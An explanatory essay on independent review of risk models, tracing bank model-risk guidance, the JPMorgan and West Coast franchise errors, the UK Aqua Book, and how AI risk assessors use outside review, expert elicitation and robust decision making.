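A label's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, so some organisations require a second group to check important models. The nuclear regulator's peer reviews and the Pentagon's independent cost estimates are examples. American bank regulators took the same approach in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They wanted banks to test whether a model's theory was sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it, and have enough influence to get it changed.

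Within a year, JPMorgan Chase showed how such a review can become a formality. In January 2012 its reviewers approved a new risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the measured risk fell by about half. Staff ran the model partly by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so a rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The mistake made the bets look safer, though it didn't cause them to fail. The portfolio went on to lose about $6 billion. In 2013 the bank's own task force reported that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly, which might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

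In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the checks depend on a bank's size, its complexity and the risks of its models. This can let reviewers focus on the most important models. But Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". This may make it harder for a reviewer to insist on delaying a profitable model.

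The banking regulators' new guidance on model risk covers simpler AI models but not generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The consultancy Protiviti reports that the regulators left these out on purpose and promised to ask for information about AI models. The best-known rules for checking models therefore don't apply to the AI systems that most worry risk assessors.

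The British government's guidance on producing sound analysis, the *Aqua Book*, grew out of errors in a rail franchise competition. In October 2012 ministers cancelled the award of the West Coast franchise after finding serious mistakes in the process. One error was that officials had left out inflation when they calculated how much money bidders should set aside against a downturn. At 2.5% inflation, a loss that costs £100 million today would cost about £145 million in fifteen years. A review of models across government followed, and the Treasury published the *Aqua Book* in 2015.

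The *Aqua Book* divides responsibility between the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst, and an assurer who checks that someone has tested it properly. A senior official is responsible for the whole process. The checks should match what depends on the answer, so a model behind a billion-pound contract needs outside review, while a small one might need only a colleague's. The person who commissions the work also has to make sure that the analyst understands the question, which addresses the mistake that led Quade to waste months on machine guns. In 2022 the National Audit Office found that departments had improved but still relied too heavily on single best estimates.

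Reviewers can find a wrong formula much more easily than they can show that a model is right. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) said that the central models of combat were almost entirely unvalidated and that most always would be. Hodges thought the models could still be useful, as long as people did not treat the output as a prediction. Models of an AI catastrophe have the same limitation.

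Reviewers can also mistake a model's correct result for an error. Majone and Quade describe researchers whose model predicted that a North American forest would shrink even without the insects that were damaging it. Everyone was sure this was false, so the researchers spent two months searching the model for errors. They later wrote that they should have spent two days looking at the available data, which supported the model.

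### What AI risk assessors use

By late 2026, outside review was the best established of these safeguards in AI. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic changed the report as a result. This came close to what bank regulators meant by "effective challenge", although METR could not have required the change. Some people who write safety cases also look for counter-arguments to their own claims.

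Assessors have also adopted structured elicitation, but in a weaker form than Cooke's. Murray and colleagues judged their nine cybersecurity experts by comparing their answers with one another's instead of with known answers. This method can't reveal an error that the whole group shares.

There are many possible seed questions about AI. Organisers could ask experts to predict the scores of a model that a company has tested but not yet released, or the result of an uplift trial that has finished but not been published. SaferAI's plan to publish predictions before uplift trials would build a similar record over time. Both approaches could identify experts whose ranges are consistently too narrow, though neither would show who is right about a catastrophe.

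The method closest to NUSAP is by Wisakanto and colleagues. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors grade dangers against standard descriptions, document their assumptions, trace the sources of uncertainty, and collect the results in a "risk report card". Readers can then see which estimates depend on evidence and which are mostly guesses.

OpenAI's decision to tighten security before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical level resembled a robust choice. The company would have lost some time and computing power if Astra had fallen short of that level, but waiting could have been far more harmful if Astra had reached it. However, OpenAI was judging a single decision, and it did so without the wide search across possible futures that robust decision making involves.

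That search may suit AI risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues observe that researchers on catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty by describing several scenarios, and have few ways to say how likely each one is. They see this as a weakness because it makes the scenarios hard to compare. But robust decision making starts with scenarios and needs probabilities only at the end. An assessor could test a set of safeguards against all the published scenarios and find the conditions under which they fail, even while experts disagree about the odds.
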